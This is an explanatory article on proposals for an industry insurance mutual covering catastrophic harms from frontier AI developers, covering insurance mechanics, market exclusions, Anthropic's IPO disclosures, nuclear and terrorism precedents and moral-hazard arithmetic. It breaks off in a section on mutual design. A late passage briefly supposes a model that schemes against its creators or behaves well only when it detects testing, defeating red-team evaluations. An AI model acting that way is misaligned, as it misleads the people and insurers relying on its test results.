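# Industry insurance mutuals and the governance of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

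## What is an industry insurance mutual, and why is one proposed for frontier AI?

An industry insurance mutual is a non-profit insurer owned and governed by its policyholders, who all come from one industry. Shipowners, nuclear power operators and law firms have run such mutuals for decades. Several writers on AI policy now propose one for frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

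In an industry mutual for frontier AI, developers would insure one another against disasters that their AI systems cause. This would make more money available to victims than a single ruined company could pay. It would also give each developer a financial reason to monitor how its rivals manage catastrophic risk, since it would share the cost of their failures. The mutual would have to collect safety information that developers now keep private, and it is unclear how much of it the public would see. No AI mutual appears to be operating, so the evidence about how one would work comes from other industries and applies to AI only by analogy.

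### Insurance in one simple case

In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first mutual fire insurer, in a city of tightly packed wooden houses. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the owners could not assess their own fire risk and did not bear the full cost of their carelessness when a fire spread.

Suppose such a town has 1,000 households, each with a house worth $200,000, and one house burns down in an average year. A family without insurance has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing its house. If each family pays an insurer a yearly premium of $200, the insurer collects $200,000, enough to rebuild the one house that burns. A real insurer would charge somewhat more to cover running costs and reserves. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay under a policy. With a limit of $150,000,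 the family whose house burned would have to pay the other $50,000 itself.

This arrangement has two familiar problems. Families who know that the fund will rebuild their house may take less care with candles, which economists call moral hazard. And if everyone pays the same $200, the baker with a wood-fired oven underpays and the owner of a brick house overpays. The brick-house owners leave, the average risk among those who stay goes up, and the premium rises. This is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy because the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. The usual remedy is risk rating, which here might mean charging the baker $600 and the owner of the brick house $80, but the insurer can only do that if it inspects the buildings. An insurer that inspects can also set conditions. Legal scholars use "regulation by insurance" to mean an insurer's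 use of premiums, conditions and inspections to change how policyholders behave. The Contributionship did this early on by encouraging brick construction and spreading fire-prevention methods.

In a bad year, wind might carry one fire through 50 houses, leaving the fund with $10 million in claims and only $1 million to pay them. A reinsurer, a company that sells insurance to insurers, may cover part of the gap. The mutual's rules may also let it demand a retrospective premium, or call, which is an extra payment from members after a large loss. If no reinsurer paid, the call would be $9,000 for each of the 1,000 families. Pooling works well when losses arrive one at a time for unrelated reasons, but badly when a single cause strikes many members together, and that weakness matters a great deal for AI.

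### Who owns the insurer, and who pays when it loses

A stock insurer belongs to investors, who keep its profits and risk losing their capital. Its customers owe nothing beyond their premiums, though their claims may go unpaid if the insurer fails. A mutual belongs to its customers, so they take the profits and losses that investors otherwise would. A group captive, an insurance company that several businesses set up together to cover themselves, is nearly the same thing.

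A pure captive belongs to one parent company and insures only that parent, so the risk stays within the corporate group. A joint underwriting association pools the resources of several insurers, usually to cover a risk that none of them would insure alone and that the ordinary market refuses.

| Type | Who owns it | Who controls it | Who bears its losses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | The companies it insures | A board that answers to the members | The members, through premiums and calls | Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited |
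| Stock insurer | Investors | A board that answers to shareholders | The investors, up to their capital | Chubb |
| Pure captive | One parent company | The parent | The parent | The captives of Google and Microsoft |
| Joint underwriting association | The participating insurers | The participating insurers, sometimes under rules that a government sets | The participating insurers, in agreed shares | American Nuclear Insurers |

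Any of the four can pass part of its risk to reinsurers, so the column on losses describes who pays first.

### Harm to outsiders and harm to oneself

Property insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding the burned house in the town. Liability insurance pays other people whom the policyholder has harmed. If the baker's fire spreads to a neighbour's property and a court holds the baker responsible, a liability policy covers the damages.

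This difference affects how well the nuclear precedent applies to AI. Proponents of an AI mutual regularly cite both American nuclear insurers in the table, but the two sell different things. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual, mainly covers its members' own losses, such as damage to a plant and the cost of a long outage. American Nuclear Insurers, the joint underwriting association, provides most of the cover for liability to the public. An AI mutual would sell mostly liability cover, so it would resemble the first insurer in structure and the second in what it covers, and neither is a full precedent.

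Property losses are roughly capped by the value of the plant, which its owner has every reason to protect, whereas liability has no such cap and the people harmed are not members of the mutual. Liability also depends on what courts decide, so an insurer can keep claims down either by preventing harm or by preventing findings of fault. Cristian Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that for liability insurers "sometimes lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety."

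Insurers are keen to cover AI companies' buildings and chips, but less keen to cover the harm that AI models might do to other people. The market for property cover is booming. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captives covering physical risk at data centres are spreading. Aon, an insurance broker, calls data centres "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in the Hindustan Times.

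### The insurance gap in late 2026

American insurers have responded to AI in four ways, according to RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026): they exclude it, amend existing policies with endorsements, sell cover that names it, or keep policies that don't mention it. The last is still by far the most common, with more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry falling under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The Hindustan Times credits that figure to Aon, while PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) traces it to a report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the insurance industry told reporters that such warnings are overblown and help to sell new AI policies.

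Insurers have meanwhile been getting approval to exclude AI explicitly from their policies. In April 2026, the news outlet The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from that report and adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that counted 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year, for general liability policies alone.

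These numbers are easy to overinterpret, because a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the industry uses, made its generative-AI exclusions optional, and AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere. Most of these policies belong to ordinary businesses that use AI, so the exclusions are better evidence of how nervous insurers are than of whether the developers themselves can buy cover.

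The developers have difficulty finding policies that are large enough. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. CSIS estimates that the whole specialist market offers at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insurers keep launching new products, but mostly for smaller buyers. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a liability policy that the insurer Cowbell will offer to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. OpenAI had assembled about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO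 filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that its insurance did not cover the full sum.

Neither sum would cover more than a small fraction of the losses from a catastrophe. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, by the figure Trout uses. A $50 million policy would have covered 0.5% of that, and OpenAI's $300 million would have covered 3%. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has some commercial interest in the shortage, but the published policy limits support his claim.

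Insurers have reasons beyond caution for holding back. The industry has long judged new risks against nine criteria of insurability, known as the Berliner framework. According to CSIS, generative AI fails the criteria on the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses and information asymmetry (the insurer cannot see what the customer is doing), and has trouble meeting most of the others. CSIS also points out that thousands of companies build on the same few models, so one model's failure could set off thousands of claims at once, from customers who appear unrelated.

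### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, published the registration statement for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. In a passage that the National Law Review quotes, the company warns that after a catastrophic AI incident no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or the expertise to cover the harm. It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all". Sellers reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

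Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger as a risk factor, since a warning in the prospectus helps them if shareholders later sue. The passage is also hedged with the word "potentially". It is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about the insurance market, because it fits the policy limits that insurers themselves publish.

Even a very valuable AI company needs an insurer, because it may be unable to pay for a catastrophe it causes. Media reports put Anthropic's possible valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, but an accident that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damages would probably also frighten off customers and investors, and the company's value would collapse just when the victims needed the money. A company that cannot pay the full damages a court could order is judgment-proof. If it could raise at most $50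 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $450 billion of a $500 billion judgment. The company would lose no more than it would from a $50 billion judgment, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

### Trout's proposal

Trout expects this market to fail. Insurers now carry catastrophic AI risk that they have not priced, and he expects them to exclude it once a disaster or a warning alerts them, much as they pulled back from terrorism cover after losing $32.5 billion in the September 11 attacks. The largest AI companies would then turn to pure captives, while smaller developers would pay exorbitant premiums or go without cover. He argues that pure captives "lack sufficient independence to be a real check on the industry" and do nothing about problems that developers share, such as the damage that one company's accident would do to the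 reputation of all.

Trout proposes that the developers set up a mutual, which he defines as "a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders". They would cover one another's losses, and each would pay a premium based on its riskiness and level of activity. If they failed to organise themselves, the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and push insurers into offering it through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects this alternative to cost more and make relations more adversarial.

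He argues for a mutual because an insurer with its own money at stake would study the risk, monitor its members and insist on safeguards. He does not rely on its ability to spread losses, and says that risk-pooling is not very effective for rare and enormous ones. A mutual with a handful of members would be more like a street of five houses than the town of 1,000, with few members to share a loss.

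He also argues that a mutual is independent enough to do this, because no single policyholder controls the board. This protects against any one member's influence, but less well against a view that all the members share, for example if they would all prefer to train the next model faster.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the long academic paper behind the essay, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to come about by default, and he calls for a narrow insurance mandate that bars pure captives. The later essay recommends trying persuasion first and using a mandate only if that fails. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which Trout published with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani in September 2026, proposes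 a mutual that would enforce standards, run peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research.

In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a related scheme without an insurer. Frontier developers would be jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company can pay, which would likewise give each of them a reason to monitor the others.

Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, a company in the business he writes about. Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, and Dattani are two of its founders. The company has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market and promotes a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". Trout says that he completed the research behind the January 2026 essay before he joined AIUC and that the company did not fund it. The academic paper lists the Centre for the Governance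 of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative as supporters.

That disclosure settles who paid for the research but does not remove the interest. AIUC would not own a non-profit mutual, but the mutual would need standards and audits, which are AIUC's line of work. The arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits, without relying on their author's neutrality. The later essay, which both founders co-wrote, calls for more caution than the academic paper.

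### What exists so far

As of November 2026, frontier developers do not appear to have formed or announced a mutual, a group captive or any other shared pool for AI liability. The closest step on record is that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, according to a source for a Financial Times report (also circulated as *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). OpenAI said it was evaluating different insurance structures and did not have a captive at the time. Any captive it set up would presumably have been a pure captive, the form that Trout wants a mandate to rule out.

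The developers do seem to be cooperating on standards. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report by The Information that the three companies are working together on an industry standards body for AI. Anthropic had suggested a limited government waiver so that such talks would not raise antitrust concerns, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the three could work together on safety without one. A standards body could write the kind of rules that a mutual would want its members to follow, but the body's members would not owe anything when one of them broke the rules and caused a disaster.

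## Could shared insurance make AI developers more careful, given how hard the risk is to price?

Insurance can make a company more or less careful, and Trout offers a two-step test for predicting which. He first asks whether something already leads companies to take too little care, since an insurer can only correct a problem that exists. He then asks whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates.

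The test starts from an imaginary company that is rational, well informed and rich enough to pay for any harm it does. If courts made it pay for every accident it caused, it would spend on safety until another dollar of precaution prevented less than a dollar of harm. Insurance could not make such a company more careful and might make it less careful. Real companies fall short of this ideal, so whether insurance could help depends on how frontier developers fall short and whether an insurer could correct it.

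### Why developers may take too little care

Developers already lose customers over many ordinary failures. A developer whose chatbot invents facts loses business to one whose chatbot doesn't, so it has a reason to fix the fault with or without an insurer. Trout sees more room for improvement in rare disasters that harm outsiders, who aren't customers and so can't take their business elsewhere.

Trout has changed his mind about how much judgment-proofness matters. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he put it first among his reasons for compulsory insurance. In the longer paper a year later, he asked whether developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.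 (He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, far below recent estimates.) He also thought that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and he concluded that other problems matter more.

That conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which reflects what insurers can pay, not how much harm an AI system could cause. Few developers could pay a $500 billion judgment. Trout's argument therefore shows that insurance can do little about judgment-proofness in the largest companies, not that the problem is small.

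Competition for market share is a more obvious problem. Money spent on preventing a rare disaster wins few customers, and a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors long before any disaster happens. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company that fears being bankrupted by poor profits more than by lawsuits takes even less care than the simple theory of judgment-proofness predicts.

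Trout argues that an insurer can help because it doesn't care which of its customers wins the AI race. He concedes that accurate premiums alone would not change the race, since each company would face the same costs and benefits as before. To improve matters, the insurer would have to act itself, such as by enforcing a minimum standard on everyone. But in an AI mutual, the competing companies would elect the board that sets this standard, and the board might choose one that suits the leader or one too low to slow anyone down.

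Another difficulty is that rivals can copy safety research. The company that pays for a discovery gets only part of the benefit, so each company does less research than all of them together would want. Trout supports this with a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. That is some evidence of a shortfall, but it doesn't establish how large the shortfall is or whether copying caused it.

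Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. If an AI developer's carelessness caused an accident, its competitors could likewise suffer much of the damage.

This danger remains even if every developer means well. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and each decides alone whether to release its own version. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Trout thinks a mutual covering all the frontier developers would be the closest practical equivalent to letting rivals vote on one another's conduct, because a mutual's members elect its board.

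Overconfidence makes all of this worse. People tend to neglect very unlikely disasters, and founders of technology start-ups are more optimistic than most. The company that moves fastest may also underestimate the danger most. Insurers, by contrast, have learned to charge more for risks they understand poorly. Trout bases this part of the argument on research into consumers, managers and entrepreneurs in general, and has no measurements of the people who run frontier developers. Overconfident companies also tend to buy too little insurance, so they might be the last to join a voluntary mutual.

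Trout also suggests that developers might expect the government to rescue them after a disaster because it considers AI vital to the economy and national security. He is less sure of this, because a government that responded with harsh regulation would give developers the opposite incentive.

### What an insurer can do

The larger the policy limit, the more moral hazard the insurer has to overcome. It has seven main tools for doing so.

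Risk rating rewards careful customers with lower premiums. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. An AI insurer would find rating risk harder, because it would need to judge whether one developer is twice as likely as another to cause a catastrophe, without a record of past catastrophes to check its judgment against.

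A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, prominent sceptics of regulation by insurance, object that a deductible is simply less insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size, as experiments with health insurance suggest. Although a deductible gives a developer a reason to prevent a catastrophe, it gives no reason to limit the damage once the loss has passed the deductible.

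Conditions of cover are safeguards that a company must adopt before an insurer will sell it a policy. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and computer failures, now commonly require multi-factor authentication, where users need a second proof of identity besides a password. Conditions may suit AI better than finely graded prices do, because the insurer only needs to know that a safeguard helps, not by how much. However, companies could meet the conditions without becoming safer, or the conditions could become outdated as AI models change.

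Inspection lets the insurer check whether a company does what it promised. Nuclear insurers send engineers into power plants, and an AI insurer could run its own tests on models. Inspectors can also give advice when they find a fault, so inspection is useful even when it doesn't affect the premium. But insurers can face lawsuits when they take on serious safety work for a customer, so some prefer not to do it.

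A mutual's strongest sanction is refusing to insure a company at all, but this only works if the company needs insurance. A rich developer could go without or set up a pure captive, which is one reason Trout wants insurance to be mandatory. Competition law also limits the sanction. American insurers are partly exempt from federal antitrust rules, but Trout notes that the exemption doesn't protect boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily keep out a rival developer.

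An insurer can also refuse to pay a claim when the policyholder broke the terms of its policy, for example through gross negligence. In liability insurance, a refusal also hurts the victims, who lose a source of compensation. The prospect of refusal gives a grossly negligent developer a strong reason to hide what happened.

Joint safety research is the tool that addresses copying most directly. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes and studies improvements such as better headlights. Developers in a mutual could likewise share the cost of research, and copying would no longer matter because they would all have paid. Trout expects such research to cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to control AI agents without fully trusting them. He doesn't expect an insurer to fund speculative new ways of building AI, because these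 wouldn't reduce claims from the products it already covers.

### Why a mutual might do better than a stock insurer

A stock insurer may not benefit from the money it spends on prevention. Rival insurers can copy its safety code, and customers who find its demands tiresome can move to a cheaper competitor. Its staff may also sell underpriced policies to grow quickly and leave the losses to their successors. In a mutual, the savings from prevention go back to the members, who are also the companies that have to take the precautions. A mutual that covers the whole industry also has no competitor to undercut it. Trout concludes that specialised insurers, and mutuals in particular, are good at controlling moral hazard.

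One of Trout's examples is weaker than it looks. Nuclear operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and afterwards they set up a mutual and a joint inspection body. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than stock insurers. But American Nuclear Insurers was a pool whose members included mutual insurance companies, according to *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

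Trout also writes that operators didn't create a mutual until after the accident. But the 1981 study describes another mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited, which insured power companies' own property, and takes a figure for its expenses from a 1977 publication. So at least one nuclear mutual seems to have existed before the accident. The accident badly frightened the industry, and that fear may explain the reforms better than mutual ownership does.

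The sceptics themselves offer better support for mutuals. Trout cites Abraham and Schwarcz for the view that mutuals are less contentious as regulators than commercial insurers are. If so, the disagreement is mostly about whether an AI mutual would behave like the successful mutuals.

### An example with five members

Suppose five developers of equal size form a mutual that insures each of them for up to $2 billion. Each has a 1% chance every year of causing a loss of that size. The expected loss is $20 million a year per member, so, ignoring running costs, the mutual charges each a flat annual premium of $20 million.

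Suppose one member of a five-member mutual can halve its risk with a safeguard that costs $5 million a year. The safeguard would cut the mutual's expected losses by $10 million a year, twice its cost. But at a flat rate, the mutual spreads that saving over all five premiums, so the member that buys the safeguard saves only $2 million. It would lose $3 million a year, while its four rivals would gain $8 million between them. Without insurance, and with enough money to pay for its own accidents, it would keep the whole $10 million saving and buy the safeguard.

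Risk rating and deductibles make each member bear more of the loss it causes. In the table, "half risk-rated" means that the mutual charges members for half of the expected losses according to their own risk and divides the other half equally among them. The deductible is $500 million.

| Arrangement | Share of its own $2 billion loss that a member bears | Yearly saving from the $5 million safeguard |
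|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 20% | $2 million |
| Flat rate with deductible | 40% | $4 million |
| Half risk-rated | 60% | $6 million |
| Half risk-rated with deductible | 70% | $7 million |
| Fully risk-rated | 100% | $10 million |
| No insurance, and able to pay | 100% | $10 million |

The safeguard pays for itself once the member bears more than half of its own loss. The deductible alone isn't enough, but half risk rating is. This assumes the mutual can tell that the safeguard works. If it can't, the premium won't reflect the improvement, and the member will have the same incentives as under a flat rate.

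The members could also vote to make the safeguard a condition of cover for everyone. Each would then spend $5 million and save $10 million, so all five would gain even at a flat rate, although none would have bought the safeguard on its own initiative. For a mutual with few members and little data, agreeing on rules may matter more than setting accurate premiums.

The policy gives developers far less reason to prevent a much larger disaster. If each developer also has a one-in-1,000 chance every year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year per developer. The mutual would pay at most $2 billion of the trillion, or 0.2%, so even a premium that exactly matched this risk would be only $2 million a year. A developer that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year and save $1 million on its annual premium.

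If the developer could raise $50 billion after such a disaster, its victims would receive $52 billion in total, about 5% of their losses. At a flat rate, each of its rivals would lose $400 million through the mutual, or 0.04% of the harm. This gives them some reason to monitor a competitor, but the incentive is small relative to the harm.

The limit also restricts how much the mutual has reason to spend on prevention. If its members expect about $100 million a year in insured losses, they would not want it to spend more than that on avoiding them, however much damage lies above the limit. Trout gives a partial answer when he discusses human extinction, which he accepts is uninsurable. He argues that when smaller and larger catastrophes have related causes, working to prevent the smaller ones also reduces the risk of the larger ones. A safeguard that stops a model from breaking into other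 companies' computers might well prevent both a $2 billion accident and a far worse one. But if the worst disaster has different causes, the policy gives the mutual almost no reason to look for them.

### The case against regulation by insurance

The sceptics think insurers usually do much less than this theory allows. Monitoring is expensive and past losses don't reliably predict future ones, so the standard tools reduce moral hazard without removing it. Research and lobbying for stricter laws benefit every insurer, so each is tempted to let the others pay for them. Trout cites examples from Abraham and Schwarcz of insurers that charged too little to win customers, and of others that encouraged customers to hide damaging information.

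Trout also lists studies that support the sceptics. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers covering company directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid being sued and did less to make workplaces fairer.

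Cyber insurance is the most worrying comparison for AI, because it also deals with software that changes quickly. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in a Lawfare article, which Trout sets out to answer, that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that makes companies safer. Cyber insurers long relied on lengthy annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. An insurer that knows little beyond those answers cannot reliably charge a careless company more than a careful one of the same size.

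Some cyber insurers also made it harder for companies to learn from breaches. The lawyers they supplied after a breach stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report might later help prove negligence. This made the company harder to sue but left it knowing less about how to prevent the next attack.

In his 2024 paper, Trout claims that these obstacles would not arise for catastrophic AI risk. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer any cover, so they would have no competitors to copy their research or take their customers. They would also have to study the causes of accidents directly, because they could not wait for enough claims to analyse. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes a single insurer and compulsory cover. If cover were voluntary, a developer that disliked the mutual's demands could leave.

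In his later essay, Trout replies more modestly that insurers can restrain an industry even if they can't tell careful companies from careless ones. Cyber insurers have made money by basing premiums on rough indicators such as a customer's size and line of business. Such premiums don't reward precautions, but they rise as a company does more of whatever is risky. An AI developer that deployed its models more widely would pay more, and he thinks this would help slow the race.

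Cyber insurance is profitable because premiums exceed claims, which could be true even if no customer became safer. Premiums also have to be large enough to affect a developer's decisions. In the five-member example, each developer pays $20 million a year. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, by the estimate that Trout uses, so the premium would be less than 0.4% of that budget. Doubling a charge of this size would hardly slow a developer down. Crude pricing could restrain AI development only if the mutual insured far larger sums or estimated the risk to be far higher.

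Trout accepts the complaint about lawyers, so he wants to change the law. If developers were liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they had been negligent, hiding evidence of negligence would gain them much less. He points to American laws of the 1910s that made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved over those years, so insurers probably deserve only part of the credit.

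### Did insurers really price nuclear accidents well?

Trout also argues that insurers price catastrophic risks quite well when they knowingly cover them, and his main example is nuclear power. He writes that as early as the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). This turned out to be roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one per 20,000.

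The 1981 study behind the one-in-400 figure gives a less impressive picture. No insurer stated the number. Chernick and colleagues were consultants who wanted to know what a new insurance pool should charge for dismantling a wrecked reactor. They took the premiums that existing insurers charged and worked out what accident rate would justify them. Their formula was:

P = (R × F × (1 − N)) / (S × A)

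Here P is the yearly chance of an accident that uses up the whole policy, R is the yearly premium for one reactor, and S is the policy limit. N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, and F is the share of all losses from accidents that use up the whole policy. A covers everything else that affects the premium, such as investment income and refunds.

American Nuclear Insurers charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year for $300 million of property cover. The consultants assumed N was 30% and F was 75%. If A is 1, the lower premium gives $1 million × 0.75 × 0.7 ÷ $300 million, or about one in 571, and the higher premium gives about one in 327. After adjusting for A and making a similar calculation for liability insurance, they settled on about one in 400, with extreme estimates of one in 750 and one in 200.

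But insurers set these 1981 premiums in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, so they already knew about the accident that supposedly proved them right. The consultants also used its cost to arrive at their figure of 75%. As of early 1981, it was the only accident of its kind in 517 reactor-years at American commercial reactors of the standard type, or in 416 without the small early ones.

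The study does mention one estimate from before the accident. In 1973 a researcher named Denenberg applied a similar method to liability premiums and got one in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues didn't adopt his method, which used the price of the last million dollars of cover. They doubted that this price meant much, because reactor owners had to buy all the cover available.

Even so, one in 1,700 is within a factor of about four of the later record, much closer than one in 20,000, so a weaker version of Trout's claim still holds. But a single accident is very little evidence. The chance of at least one accident in 517 reactor-years would have been about 73% if the true rate were one in 400, 26% if it were one in 1,700, and only 2.6% if it were one in 20,000. The record therefore counts against the lowest rate but can't really distinguish between the other two.

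The three estimates were also for somewhat different events. The government estimated the chance of a reactor's core melting, and assumed that accidents causing major damage to a plant were much more common. Denenberg's estimate was for a disaster large enough to exhaust the liability cover, which Three Mile Island had not done by 1981. The consultants warned that the government's results were not strictly comparable with theirs, although they also thought the government's estimate might be biased.

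The study also found that the premiums of the nuclear mutuals revealed much less about risk than those of the commercial pool. For Nuclear Mutual Limited, the consultants could only place the implied accident rate between one in 277 and one in 2,173, because the mutual could demand up to 14 times the yearly premium from its members after a loss. An insurer that can bill its members after a loss has less need to get the price right in advance. If an AI mutual relied on such payments, outsiders could learn little about risk from its premiums.

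The study also casts doubt on the idea that nuclear insurers paid attention because they had so much to lose. In 1980 the worst single accident would have cost American Nuclear Insurers $460 million, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half of that. The rest came to about 4% of a year's profits for the insurers the consultants examined, and much less than 1% of their net worth. Most of the insurers' 1979 annual reports that the consultants read barely mentioned Three Mile Island. A $400 million call on a developer worth $1 trillion would be a smaller burden still, at 0.04% of its value.

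AI insurers would also learn more slowly from experience than nuclear insurers did. About 70 reactors were in service in 1981, so each year added about 70 reactor-years of evidence. Five AI developers would need more than a century to accumulate 517 company-years, and by then the data from the early years would no longer be useful evidence about the technology.

### Terrorism, and what AI tests can tell an insurer

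Before 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary policies without paying attention to the risk or pricing it. When they pulled back after the September 11 attacks, large construction projects stalled because banks would not lend to uninsured builders, and the federal government had to provide subsidised support. Its programme charges insurers flat rates, and only after a loss. Trout cites evidence that the programme has made insurers less careful than similar programmes abroad have.

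Trout concludes that insurers can handle a danger they have noticed, even a very uncertain one, but not one nobody has thought of. This is plausible, but some of the pattern comes from selection. Insurers cover the risks they believe they can price and exclude the others, as many are now doing with AI. The risks they knowingly cover are therefore bound to look better priced.

One advantage AI has over nuclear power is that testers can attack a live model cheaply and as often as they like, a practice known as red-teaming. Nobody can melt down a working reactor to see how often its safety systems fail. Trout adds that insurers already know roughly what a copyright lawsuit or a public scandal costs. An insurer could therefore estimate the cost of many everyday failures, such as faulty code or leaked private data, before paying any claims.

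Testing gives an insurer only part of what it needs to price catastrophic risk. Suppose testers get a model to give real help with a computer virus in two out of every 1,000 attempts. The insurer can use this rate to compare two developers, or to check whether a new safeguard works. To set a premium, it would also need to know how many criminals will try, how many will succeed in spreading the virus, and how much damage it will do. These tests cannot supply those numbers. They may be good enough to support conditions of cover and some risk rating, while the insurer still has to guess the right overall price.

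Some dangers are hard to test for. Harm may arise when many AI agents from different companies interact, and a test of any one model would miss it. It might also be impossible to show which developer was to blame, in which case a liability policy might never pay out. Test results go out of date when the developer releases its next model, which may have abilities that nobody thought to test.

Cyber insurers have struggled with attackers who change their methods to get around defences. Trout expects less of this with AI, at least as long as AI systems aren't scheming against their creators. That exception covers one of the disasters that safety researchers fear most. If a model behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested, the insurer would see a clean result and lower the premium on a dangerous product. Since the insurer could not rely on test results, it would have to examine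 the safeguards around the model, such as limits on which computers it can reach.

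## How would an AI mutual be set up, and who would pay after a catastrophe?

A mutual that cannot price catastrophes accurately in advance has to collect much of the money afterwards. Its founding rules must specify who has to join, how much the mutual will pay, how members divide a loss and what happens when the money runs out. Several writers have outlined such rules, though some of their schemes could work without a mutual.

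### Five proposals

The simplest proposal is a mutual that developers could choose whether to join, with a policy limit chosen by its members. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want it to draw on the expertise of conventional insurers and reinsurers, but they don't expect those companies to supply most of the money.

Trout would remove that choice for a few companies at the very frontier. He would require each to carry about $2 billion or more in liability cover for named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the dangers they usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure, harm from biological or nuclear weapons, and breakdowns that spread through large numbers of AI agents. The insurer could not be a pure captive and would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, which grades insurers' ability to pay claims.

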